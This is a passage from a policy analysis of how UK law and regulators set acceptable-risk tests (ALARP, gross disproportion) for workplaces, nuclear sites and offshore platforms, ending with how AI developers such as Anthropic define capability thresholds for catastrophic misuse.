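Section 40 strengthens the duty by placing part of the burden of proof on the employer. The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the work exposed people to a risk. The employer must then prove its case, but only on the balance of probabilities. In the hypothetical case, the operator would have to show that the shut-off system was not worth installing, rather than the prosecutor having to show that it was.

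This departs from the usual rule that the prosecution proves every part of a crime. The Court of Appeal upheld the departure in *R v Davies* (2002) against the objection that it violated the presumption of innocence. The court reasoned in part that employers choose to run their businesses and are well placed to know what precautions they could have taken.

The prosecution cannot rely on a trivial or fanciful danger. Lord Hope explained in *R v Chargot*, according to the lawyers Elliott and Appleby, that the Act covers material risks that any reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Howe and Son* that a company's size and financial strength do not affect the degree of care it owes, because otherwise people working for small firms would be in greater danger. Courts can impose unlimited fines and, since 2009, have been able to imprison individuals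 for up to two years for breaching the general duties.

Inspectors make most ALARP decisions day to day, and few reach a court. ONR notes in its guide for inspectors that the ALARP test applies only to duties that the law qualifies with "so far as is reasonably practicable". Cost does not excuse a failure to comply with a duty that lacks this qualification.

### Disputes over the test

The European Commission objected to the qualification itself. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure the safety and health of workers "in every aspect related to the work". It let member states relax that responsibility only for unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control, or for exceptional events whose consequences the employer could not have avoided even with all due care. The Commission argued that the British test also let employers escape liability by showing that a precaution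 cost too much.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, C-127/05, in June 2007. It held that the directive did not make employers liable for every accident regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not proved that the British wording fell short of the directive's requirements. The British test therefore remained in force, but the court did not find that it gave workers enough protection.

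British lawyers have argued more about the word "gross", which is not in the 1974 Act. Elliott and Appleby contend that *Edwards* is weak authority for it. The case was a civil claim under an older statute, and Asquith acknowledged that the court had too little evidence about the risk and the sacrifice, so his test did not decide the outcome. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), no judge in the House of Lords used the phrase "gross disproportion", although two referred to Asquith's judgment. Lord Oaksey asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk. Lord Reid thought an employer must take a practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances.

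The strongest judicial criticism of the gross disproportion test came in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a claim by workers for hearing loss caused by noise. The Supreme Court found for the employers by a majority that included Lord Mance, who called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". The two dissenting judges did refer to the test. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) attributes the remark to the Court, but Mance gave it as his own opinion, using the words "in my view". HSE still applies the test.

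The word matters in practice because, without any weighting, the most the hypothetical operator would have to spend falls from £79,200 to £26,400, and it could leave out the £60,000 system. Elliott and Appleby would go further in criminal cases. They suggest valuing a prevented death at about £1.5 million for civil liability and about £0.5 million for criminal guilt, on the grounds that a crime should require a more serious lapse and that the prosecution must prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt. At the lower value, the operator could refuse to spend more than £8,000 on the shut-off system without committing a crime.

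The critics' argument from the standard of proof is hard to reconcile with section 40, since they accept that the employer has to prove reasonable practicability. The weighting also gives some protection against error. If the operator underestimates the chance of an explosion by a factor of three, a disproportion factor of 3 leads it to spend about what an unweighted test would require with the right estimate. But the critics are right to complain about uncertainty, since neither Parliament nor the courts have set the disproportion factor. In 2008 the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee raised the same concern and asked for a Law Commission review, which the government refused.

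Reform has started in the nuclear sector. In November 2025 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed changing the legal test from what is grossly disproportionate to what is proportionate. Burges Salmon, the law firm that published Nail's article, had proposed substantially the same test. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promised to define the term in legislation for nuclear employers, but ruled out changing the tolerability framework or its numerical boundaries for other industries.

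In June 2025, HSE stated that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and have had only minor updates, in 2003. It also planned to republish the tolerability framework as web pages without changing the principles. HSE does not appear to have published revised guidelines yet.

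## How are the tests applied to nuclear sites, and why are they being revised?

HSE wrote the first version of its three-region framework for nuclear power stations, and ONR has since turned it into a detailed set of radiation doses and accident frequencies. A nuclear operator has the same general duties under the 1974 Act as any other employer, but it also needs a licence and must defend its safety case to ONR's inspectors. Since 2025 the government has been trying to make this system less cautious, because ministers believe it makes reactors much more expensive without making them safer.

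### From licence to safety case

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody can install or operate a nuclear power station without a licence from ONR. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a draft for consultation, explains that Licence Condition 23(1) requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. The case must demonstrate that the operations are safe and identify the limits and conditions that keep them safe.

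These limits become rules for running the plant. If the safety argument depends on the coolant staying below a certain temperature, the operator has to write that temperature into its operating rules. If the argument depends on a standby pump, the safety case should specify how staff will inspect and test the pump. The safety case should also cover procedures, training and emergency plans.

A safety case consists mostly of claims and intentions at the early design stage, but it should contain the full argument and evidence by the time the plant operates. The operator must then keep it up to date as equipment ages or an incident reveals something new. Licence Condition 15 also requires periodic reviews of the whole case. Contractors may do much of the work, but the licence holder cannot delegate its responsibility for nuclear safety.

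ONR's inspectors assess the case against the Safety Assessment Principles, which cover everything from the choice of site to decommissioning. They examine a sample of the case and look more closely where the risk is greater, the design is new or the operator has performed poorly. Where the hazard is high or the risk is uncertain, they may concentrate on the hazard itself, so an operator cannot rely on a low calculated probability alone.

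Most of the Principles are not legal requirements. Inspectors choose the ones that fit the plant, and an operator can use a different approach if it achieves equivalent safety. Either way, the law requires the operator to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

### Safety Levels and Objectives

The 2014 edition of the Principles contains nine numerical targets, each with two values. The Basic Safety Level separates unacceptable from tolerable risk, and the Basic Safety Objective separates tolerable from broadly acceptable risk. The table gives the main values, with doses in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that reflects the harm radiation can do to the body.

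| What the target covers | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Normal dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv a year (legal limit) | 1 mSv a year |
| Normal dose to any person off the site | 1 mSv a year (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv a year |
| A person's risk of death from a radiation accident at the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |

The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the annual Objective for people off the site.

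That Objective comes from a calculation set out in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a government taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton (Fingleton, 2025). HSE regards a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death a year as broadly acceptable. Radiation regulators assume that the risk of fatal cancer rises in proportion to dose, by 5% for every 1,000 mSv, and that no dose is harmless. On this "linear no-threshold" model, a dose of 0.02 mSv carries a 1 in 1,000,000 risk.

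The Objective for radiation workers, a dose of 1 mSv, does not fit the same pattern. On the linear model it carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times HSE's boundary. The regulator lowered the dose Objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although its estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. The Objectives therefore partly reflect what the industry had shown it could achieve.

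For accidents, the permitted frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in dose, so the scale gives probability and severity equal weight. The Safety Level is once a year for all accidents, taken together, that would give someone off the site between 0.1 and 1 mSv. For doses above 1,000 mSv, it is once in 10,000 years. ONR has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill 100 or more people.

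All these values except the two legal limits are guidance for inspectors, and the ALARP duty applies whether or not a plant meets them. An operator that has reached an Objective must still make any further reasonably practicable improvement, while one that has not reached it can stop if every remaining measure would be grossly disproportionate.

In practice, the values determine how closely inspectors scrutinise a plant. If a plant exceeds a Safety Level that is not a legal limit, its operator can keep running it only if it shows that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise, ONR will consider shutting the plant down. Once a plant reaches the Objective, ONR does not consider further scrutiny a reasonable use of its resources. According to Fingleton, the commonly used disproportion factor falls from 10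 at the Safety Level to 1 at the Objective, where the test becomes an ordinary comparison of cost and benefit.

Sometimes an operator needs to run a higher risk temporarily, for instance to repair a fault. Under the 2026 draft, it cannot justify this solely by the short duration or by averaging the risk over a longer period. ONR also warns inspectors to be cautious if an operator keeps extending the higher-risk period because it has not finished the work.

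### The Taskforce's case for reform

The Prime Minister announced the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in February 2025 and asked it to find ways of building nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without compromising safety. Its final report in November described the UK as the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Fingleton attributes part of the cost to incentives. The system punishes regulators for failures but cannot reward them for successes, and many operators have little reason to challenge expensive demands because they face so little competition.

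Fingleton argues that the Objectives have become a particular problem because designers and regulators treat them as requirements. Defenders of the current system reply that an Objective only marks the point at which inspectors should stop asking for more. But the Principles also describe the Objectives as reflecting modern standards and expectations, and the words "target" and "objective" encourage designers to aim for them. Few operators use cost-benefit analysis to argue against adding more safety features. Most ALARP assessments rely on qualitative arguments, and operators often find it easier to add a feature than to explain why they left it out.

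Two of the Taskforce's examples concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that Hitachi GE submitted for approval in the UK. The design placed the pool for used fuel on the operating deck, which is standard for reactors of this type. Some ONR inspectors objected. They cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different kind of reactor, as good practice. One alternative, a ramp, would have needed a structure 230 metres long. Hitachi GE eventually won acceptance for the original design, but the dispute took significant time and money.

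The reactor's designers also added high-efficiency filters to parts of the ventilation system. Fingleton calls the change expensive, without giving its price, and says it reduced the dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If that means the public limit, the filters reduced a person's dose by 0.0001 mSv a year. Under the linear model, each year's reduction lowers the risk of fatal cancer by 1 in 200 million. Almost any substantial cost would be grossly disproportionate to such a small benefit, unless a very large number of people received it.

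In the third example, by contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months on a programme by successfully arguing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new facility.

These cases are good evidence of excessive caution but weaker evidence that the law is at fault, because the Atomic Weapons Establishment made its saving under the existing test and Hitachi GE kept its fuel pool where it was. Outsiders also cannot check the details, because the Taskforce did not cite the evidence behind its case studies. It said that the responses were complex in form and that it wanted to protect respondents' privacy and let them speak openly.

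Fingleton's comparison with other countries also needs some care. International guidance recommends planning for a public dose of no more than 0.3 mSv a year from any one source, and operators in Canada and Japan typically use 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. These figures are planning caps, whereas the British Objective of 0.02 mSv is the level at which inspectors stop pursuing further reductions. The UK Health Security Agency recommends the same 0.3 mSv cap, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.3 mSv does not by itself show that British standards are 15 times stricter.

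The Taskforce made three recommendations on the test itself:

- The government, rather than regulators, should define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. It should also direct ONR to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to.
- Regulators should review all their numerical targets against the new definition and international levels.
- New regulations should replace "grossly disproportionate" with a test of what is proportionate to the risk.

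Fingleton argues that ministers should be involved because tolerability depends on how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. Regulators have had to make that judgement because the government never made it clearly. The proposed direction would also move British practice closer to a pass/fail threshold, because ONR would presume that an operator below a certain level had done enough. However, the Taskforce did not recommend a fixed dose that would always count as ALARP.

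The new proportionality test would take account of the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm and how badly, and the cost and difficulty of the measure. It would also consider official guidance and whether the measure might prevent a "desirable activity". That last factor could matter a great deal for a power station, since an operator could cite the lost electricity production.

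### What the government agreed to do

The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations and published its plan in March 2026, but it left some of the hardest questions open. It promised that an independent expert panel would report by June on how the nuclear sector should apply the tolerability framework. The panel would compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and British regulators of other dangerous industries. It would also consider whether HSE's framework is a sensible basis for numerical targets, and whether ministers should issue the direction the Taskforce wanted.

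The plan ruled out changing the legal dose limits or the linear no-threshold model, but it criticised the 0.02 mSv Objective for leading to safety upgrades with no health benefits. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the linear model, which the plan calls the best toolkit available, because under that model every reduction in dose has some benefit. The stronger argument is that the benefit can be too small to justify the cost.

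The government's comparison of 0.02 mSv with the average annual dose has a similar weakness. People cannot avoid most natural radiation, whereas a power station adds to their exposure. HSE set its boundary by considering how much extra risk people accept for a benefit, so the size of the background dose does not determine whether an addition is acceptable.

The government promised to consult on its definition of gross disproportion by summer 2026 and aimed to settle the secondary legislation before the end of the year. It said it would consider the Taskforce's wording without reducing protection for workers or the public. These two commitments may conflict. If the usual factor is already 1 at the Objective, replacing "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate" would change little for very low risks, such as those the ventilation filters addressed. It would change most near the Safety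 Level, where operators may currently have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

### ONR's draft Principles

On 27 July 2026, ONR opened a consultation on new Principles. The draft replaces "Basic Safety Objectives" with "Regulatory Focus Levels" and "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", so that designers no longer mistake them for goals. It keeps the term "Basic Safety Levels". ONR (2026) also proposes raising four dose values.

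| Dose | 2014 Objective | 2026 draft Focus Level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, employee who does not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv a year | 0.5 mSv a year |
| Normal operation, any person off the site | 0.02 mSv a year | 0.1 mSv a year |
| Faults the design must withstand, person on the site | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Faults the design must withstand, person off the site | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

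Once a plant meets a Focus Level, inspectors should not seek further safety improvements if the risk estimate is credible. The 2014 edition already discouraged them from spending time on such low risks, so the main changes are that the instruction is firmer and the doses are higher. The operator's legal duty stays the same.

Suppose a power station gives each of 1,000 neighbours a dose of 0.05 mSv a year. This is above the Objective in the 2014 Principles, so an inspector could press the operator to reduce it, but it is below the Focus Level in the draft, under which the inspector should not press for a reduction.

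A filter that halved the dose for the next 60 years would prevent 0.075 expected deaths on the linear model. That benefit would be worth about £124,000 before discounting, using the £1.65 million value per prevented death in HSE's old guidance. If the filter cost £10 million, the cost would be grossly disproportionate under the existing law, and the draft would help an operator resist pressure to buy it. If it cost £20,000, the operator would have a legal duty to fit it, but no inspector would ask about it.

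The sum is only a rough guide, because the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie British radiation law, cautions against predicting deaths by adding up tiny doses across many people. Still, it shows that the draft could prevent some wasteful spending but also some cheap improvements.

The choice of 0.1 mSv is hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. ONR still defines the Focus Level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region and repeats HSE's risk figure of 1 in 1,000,000 for that boundary. On the linear model, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of 1 in 200,000, five times as high. ONR justifies the new value by citing doses around nuclear sites, modern designs and how accurately people can measure small doses. These are practical reasons for not pursuing very low doses, but they do not show that the risk is broadly acceptable. ONR could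 remove the inconsistency by no longer tying its dose values to HSE's boundary, and whether it should is one of the questions before the expert panel.

The draft also gives operators more freedom to choose their own measures of risk. An operator should have its own criteria but does not have to copy ONR's. In this respect, the operator would resemble a provider under the EU Code. However, the operator's criteria do not replace the ALARP duty, and inspectors can still compare the results with ONR's figures.

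ONR has also changed how its inspectors use relevant good practice. The Taskforce had complained that operators treated examples in ONR's guidance as rules, and that each new design could raise the standard for the next one even if the risk had not increased. ONR responded in September 2026 with a policy, "Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement", which it says supports efficient regulation without lowering safety standards.

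Because the policy allows relevant practice to come from many sources, including other industries and countries, Hitachi GE could have cited foreign experience with its fuel pool more confidently under it, but an inspector could also cite a demanding practice from elsewhere. Much will depend on whether inspectors accept that the operator should normally identify the relevant practice, as the Taskforce and the government want.

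### The case against reform

Some critics doubt that the Taskforce started with an open mind. Paul Dorfman describes three of its five members as proponents of the nuclear industry in a letter included in *Quick & Easy nuclear approval* (2025), a post by the local anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND. The government had announced the Taskforce under the headline "Government rips up rules to fire-up nuclear power". Dorfman also suggests that nuclear regulation may be slow because the work itself takes a long time.

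Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex object more broadly in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government has downplayed safety risks and never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. They also suspect a military motive, since keeping Britain's submarine-building industry going costs more than £5 billion a year.

The point about alternatives is fair to the extent that Fingleton took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It could also affect the new legal test. If an operator can argue that a safety measure would prevent a desirable activity, somebody has to decide how desirable that activity is, which depends partly on what else could supply the electricity.

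Weaker protection is probably a greater danger for accidents than for routine doses. A neighbour's risk at the new Focus Level would still be only a twentieth of HSE's upper limit for the public. But a weaker disproportion test would let operators reject more measures against serious accidents, whose probabilities are hardest to estimate and whose consequences are largest. The draft Principles leave ONR's accident frequencies unchanged, so this concern applies mainly to the promised legislation.

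Recent inspection results show why some people want a strong regulator. nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026) reproduces an account of the Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report, which found the industry safe but its performance variable. The problems included industrial safety at Sellafield, and ONR had moved the Hartlepool power station into its category of significantly enhanced attention. These findings suggest that operators may not always make improvements without pressure from an inspector. They are not evidence against a higher dose value for neighbours, because none of the problems concerned doses that small.

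Opponents also have grounds to worry about ONR's independence. The UK government plans to give ONR the power to consider economic growth, climate and national security. Ministers want to improve pay for regulators' specialist staff, on condition of cultural change. The Chancellor has also written to organisations across the industry asking how they intend to increase their risk appetite within the law, according to evidence on the UK Parliament website.

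A government can reasonably set policy on how much risk is worth running, and an elected minister has a better claim than an inspector to make that choice. It is harder to stop general pressure for speed from influencing decisions about particular plants. The energy department chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Implementation Panel, which oversees the reforms and is separate from the expert panel on risk. The Implementation Panel's terms of reference, published on ONR's website, require it to stay clearly separate from formal regulatory decisions. This protects ONR from direct instructions on a safety case, but an inspector who knows what ministers want may still hesitate to ask for an expensive change.

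### Progress by December 2026

The expert panel missed its June deadline, and ONR was still waiting for the findings when it published its draft in late July. On 30 September Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The think tank also found that some of the work on defining risk was more than 90 days late. The panel does not appear to have published its conclusions by early December.

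The final Principles do not appear to have been published either. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR aims to publish them by the end of the year. It intends to update the risk framework once it has the panel's findings and has left open a further revision after 2026. The Focus Levels in the first published version may therefore change.

There is also no sign yet of the regulations that would define gross disproportion, so the old test still applies. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that the government aims to finish the wider overhaul by the end of 2027, including legislation for a new commission to settle disagreements between regulators. ONR says in *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026) that it is acting as lead regulator for the sector until Parliament passes that legislation.

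## How are the tests applied to offshore oil and gas installations?

On 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a temporary fitting on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental, and exploded. The fires burst high-pressure pipelines, which fed several hundred kilograms of gas a second into the blaze, and much of the platform collapsed into the sea. The disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers. Pape (1992), who headed safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, reports in *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* that most of them died from fumes in the accommodation block. Pape thought many might have lived if they had trusted the block to hold out for a known time and if their escape routes had been protected.

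A Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, led the public inquiry. The Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, told MPs that Cullen blamed poor communication and weak management (Hansard, 1990). Occidental's permit-to-work system, which should tell each shift what others are repairing, had already failed in an earlier accident for which a court fined the company. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, but had paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. An opposition MP, Frank Dobson, quoted Cullen's description of the inspectors as "inadequately trained, guided and led".

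According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), operators had followed the same rigid rules on every installation before the disaster. Cullen concluded that each operator should instead have to demonstrate, in a safety case, that its own installation was safe. A regulator would examine each safety case, and a new installation could not start work until its case was accepted. The government agreed to all 106 of Cullen's recommendations and moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE. The first Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993.

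### What the operator must demonstrate

Under the current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), major accidents include fires, explosions and losses of well control that kill or seriously injure someone, or have a significant potential to do so. They also include major structural damage, failures of divers' life support, and serious environmental harm from such events.

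In the safety case, the operator must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident. It must assess how likely each accident is and what its consequences would be, and show that it has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control the risk. It must also show that its management system is adequate, including its control of contractors, and that it has arranged for sufficiently independent people to audit that system. These last requirements reflect Cullen's criticisms of Occidental.

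The regulation that lists these demonstrations does not mention ALARP. The 1992 Regulations required operators to show that they had reduced major accident risks as far as reasonably practicable, but a 2005 revision instead required them to show that they would comply with safety law. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, explains that the change did not lower the standard, because that law includes the 1974 Act. HSE lists APOSC as current guidance.

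### What acceptance means

The operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before the platform starts operating, unless the regulator agrees to a shorter period. For oil and gas, the regulator is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly. The platform cannot operate until they accept the case.

When HSE accepts a safety case, it accepts the operator's argument. Under the draft of the first Regulations, which Pape quotes, HSE did this by notifying the operator that it was satisfied with the case made for health and safety. HSE might follow up references or visit the platform first. Acceptance did not reduce the operator's responsibility for safety, so operators cannot treat it as proof that the platform is safe or that they have met all their legal duties.

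Even after the regulator accepts a safety case, the 2015 Regulations require the operator to review the whole case at least every five years. A revision that materially changes the case takes effect only once the regulator accepts it. The regulator can also order revisions. If it rejects the revisions the operator submits, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating.

### The numbers used offshore

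| Measure | Figure | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death from all causes at work | No more than 1 in 1,000 a year | HSE suggested it as a general limit, and the offshore industry uses it |
| Loss of the temporary refuge | Below 1 in 1,000 a year, for a refuge meant to last at least one hour | HSE, as a starting point for companies |
| Spending to prevent one expected death | At least £6 million | Industry practice, which HSE treats as a minimum |

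The temporary refuge, usually the accommodation block, is the protected place where people gather in an emergency while they decide whether to fight the fire, wait or leave. The refuge is lost if conditions inside become deadly before people have had time to gather, decide and get away. HSE proposed the one-hour minimum because it judged that these steps would usually take at least that long.

The limit on the chance of a refuge failing and the limit on a worker's individual risk of death are both 1 in 1,000 a year. If a refuge were exactly at its limit and any failure killed everyone on the installation, a worker who spent half the year offshore would face a 1 in 2,000 risk of death each year from refuge failure alone. That would leave half of the individual limit for all other risks, such as helicopter crashes and falls.

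Pape wrote that HSE expected companies to set their own criteria eventually, including for the refuge. HSE's initial figure seems to have remained in use, since HSE describes 1 in 1,000 a year as the generally accepted threshold of intolerability in its later guidance for inspectors.

That guidance, HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, shows how an operator can hide a failure to meet the threshold. Suppose a platform's refuge would fail once in 500 years, which is intolerable, but crews are on board for only a tenth of the year. Some operators have multiplied such figures together, which here would give a reported frequency of once in 5,000 years. HSE allows this adjustment when calculating an individual worker's risk, but not when calculating how often the refuge fails.

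Even an honest risk estimate may not be enough if it falls just below a limit. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), which the industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, wrote for its members, states that the gap between the assessed risk and the limit must significantly exceed any uncertainty in the assessment.

### A blast wall

The guidance also covers protection against explosions. If the operator can build a structure that withstands the worst possible explosion, it does not need to estimate how often explosions might happen. If building such a structure is impracticable, the operator has to assess the risk and choose a design that reduces it to ALARP.

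A hypothetical platform has 80 people on board and 20 years of production left. The wall between the gas compressors and the refuge can withstand a blast pressure of 1 bar. The worst explosion would reach 4 bar, but the platform could not carry the weight of a wall that strong. The operator could strengthen the wall to withstand 2 bar for £800,000.

The operator expects an explosion of between 1 and 2 bar once in 5,000 years and a stronger one once in 20,000 years. Either would break through the present wall and kill 40 people. The chance of losing the refuge to an explosion is therefore 1 in 4,000 a year. This is within the limit if fires and other hazards add little, but the operator must still show that the risk is ALARP.

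The operator checks the existing wall against relevant good practice and then looks for other ways to reduce the risk. HSE prefers measures that prevent accidents to measures that protect people from their effects, so the operator also considers a faster gas shut-off system. This would cost £50,000 and halve the frequency of both kinds of explosion. The table uses the offshore figure of £6 million per death prevented.

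| Option | Deaths prevented over 20 years | Spending limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger wall alone | 0.16 | £960,000 | £800,000 |
| Shut-off system alone | 0.10 | £600,000 | £50,000 |
| Stronger wall, with the shut-off system already fitted | 0.08 | £480,000 | £800,000 |
| Both together | 0.18 | £1,080,000 | £850,000 |

The operator clearly must fit the shut-off system, but the wall is harder to decide. The wall passes on its own and fails once the shut-off system is in place, but the two measures pass when assessed together. Oil & Gas UK recognises that one measure can make another unnecessary, and suggests also considering how certain each benefit is. HSE's now-withdrawn *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* told inspectors to compare every option and combination with the same starting point. It also said that a less protective option could not be chosen merely because it was significantly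 cheaper. On that approach, the operator would probably have to install both.

The result also depends on uncertain figures. The £6 million is £1 million per death prevented, multiplied by a disproportion factor of 6 to allow for accidents that kill many people. Using HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million would raise the spending limit for the wall in the third row to £792,000, almost exactly its price. The withdrawn guidance also warned that estimates of accident frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If explosions were only twice as frequent as the operator thought, the wall's price would be within the limit even at £1 million per death.

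HSE therefore tells its assessors to look especially hard at risk calculations that an operator uses to reject a safety measure. If the uncertainty is large, the operator should replace doubtful estimates with cautious ones, which makes the wall more likely to be built.

Oil & Gas UK gives a similar example in which the operator had to add protection. A new pipeline would raise the average platform worker's risk from 3 to 3.4 in 10,000 a year, about a third of the limit. Some similar North Sea pipelines had a seabed valve to cut off the gas and others did not, so good practice did not settle whether this one needed a valve. The analysis found that flames from a leak could reach the refuge and the lifeboats, and that fitting the valve was reasonably practicable.

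### Has the regime worked?

No British platform has had a comparable disaster since Piper Alpha. HSE (2022) recorded no deaths offshore in 2021 and four in the previous ten years. Its head of offshore safety wrote in 2006 that the Regulations had played a significant part in reducing incidents, although HSE was judging its own regime.

The lack of another disaster is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of 200 platforms had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, Britain would have one every 50 years on average, and there would be about an even chance of none in the 33 years since 1993. The record does suggest that platforms are on average much safer than the refuge limit requires. If each of the 200 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its refuge each year, one would be lost about every five years.

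Oil and gas leaks are more common, so they give more information. The table uses HSE's figures from *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), which Offshore Energies UK (formerly Oil & Gas UK) hosts on its website.

| Year | All releases | Reportable under Britain's general accident rules | Significant | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 85 | 62 | 21 | 0 |
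| 2024 | 92 | 62 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 67 | 56 | 19 | 0 |

The total fell by 27% in 2025, but most of the drop was in minor releases that operators report only under rules derived from an EU directive. Excluding those, the fall was about 10%. The drop in significant releases is more encouraging, though HSE has not validated the figures and a single year is too short to establish a trend. The severity classes should also be read with caution because they do not depend only on the amount released. The 2025 list includes a "minor" release of 6,890 kg of gas and a "significant" one of 0.05 kg.

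### Paperwork and convenient arguments

The regime's critics worry that a safety case can become a document that satisfies the regulator but has little effect on the platform. HSE's inspection results give them some support. Installations need an accepted safety case to operate, yet HSE raised 752 cases of non-compliance in 114 inspections in 2021, about 6.6 per inspection. Astutis, a safety training company, reports that HSE raised another 616 in 2024 but issued only 23 enforcement notices and prosecuted nobody. Astutis suspects HSE took so little formal action partly because it regulates cooperatively and partly because many of the faults were not serious enough for a notice.

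The usual reply is that acceptance was meant to work alongside other checks. Inspectors found these faults because HSE keeps checking platforms after it has accepted their safety cases, and the Regulations also require independent verification of safety-critical equipment. But neither inspection nor verification can make managers curious about small signs of trouble. In a later speech reported by Energy Voice, Cullen said that people had treated warning signs before accidents as commonplace or misread them as harmless, and that managers' attitudes often shape those of the workforce.

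Another criticism is that operators use ALARP to justify what they have already decided to do. In one version, which the offshore industry calls "reverse ALARP", a safety device breaks on an old platform and the operator argues that repairing it would cost too much for the few years of production left. Oil & Gas UK rejects this argument on the grounds that the operator's original decision to install the device shows that having it is good practice. But an operator can remove a device if the hazard has gone. One example in the guidance is a platform whose wells now produce so much water that parts of its fire-fighting system no longer protect anything flammable.

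A subtler version of the problem can arise with new platforms. By the time an operator submits its safety case, it may have built most of the structure, and a change that would have been cheap at the design stage can cost millions. The operator can then more easily argue that the improvement is not reasonably practicable. The Regulations reduce this problem by requiring the operator to send the regulator details of the design early enough to act on the regulator's comments. But the regulator does not have to accept the design at that stage, so an operator can still go ahead and hope to persuade the regulator later.

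### Permission to operate

Despite these weaknesses, the regulator's power to withhold acceptance gives an operator a strong reason to answer difficult questions. If HSE does not accept the safety case, the platform stands idle at the operator's expense. The EU Code has no equivalent, since a provider can put its model on the market without waiting for the AI Office to assess its Model Report. Such a power has a precedent in EU law, though. The 2015 Regulations implemented an EU directive on offshore safety, and HSE's 2025 release report lists accepting safety cases among the regulator's functions under that directive.

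## What acceptance criteria have AI providers adopted?

Offshore operators mostly work with risk limits that HSE or their own industry set years ago. AI providers have had to write their own criteria, and most have described what a dangerous model could do rather than set a limit on the harm it may cause. Under a typical framework, the provider specifies a capability and commits to certain safeguards once a model has it. Senior staff then judge whether the model has the capability and whether the safeguards are good enough.

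Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published such a document since September 2023. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary and covers only the catastrophic risks that Anthropic considers most important. Anthropic addresses additional or different legal requirements in separate documents, such as a Frontier Compliance Framework, which has its own tiers. The policy is therefore a good guide to how Anthropic thinks about acceptable risk, but it doesn't include everything the company has promised regulators.

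### Thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new kinds of weapon, and a model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

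Footnotes define CB-2 more precisely. The team might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading universities, but it cannot recruit certain specialists, who number in the hundreds worldwide. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be if the best AI models were those of 2023, so the threshold doesn't rise as people get used to better models. The definition includes no probability that anyone will build such a weapon.

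Several other companies adopted similar acceptance criteria in 2025. OpenAI did so in its *Preparedness Framework* (April), Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September), Amazon in its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (February) and xAI in its *Risk Management Framework* (August). Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force.

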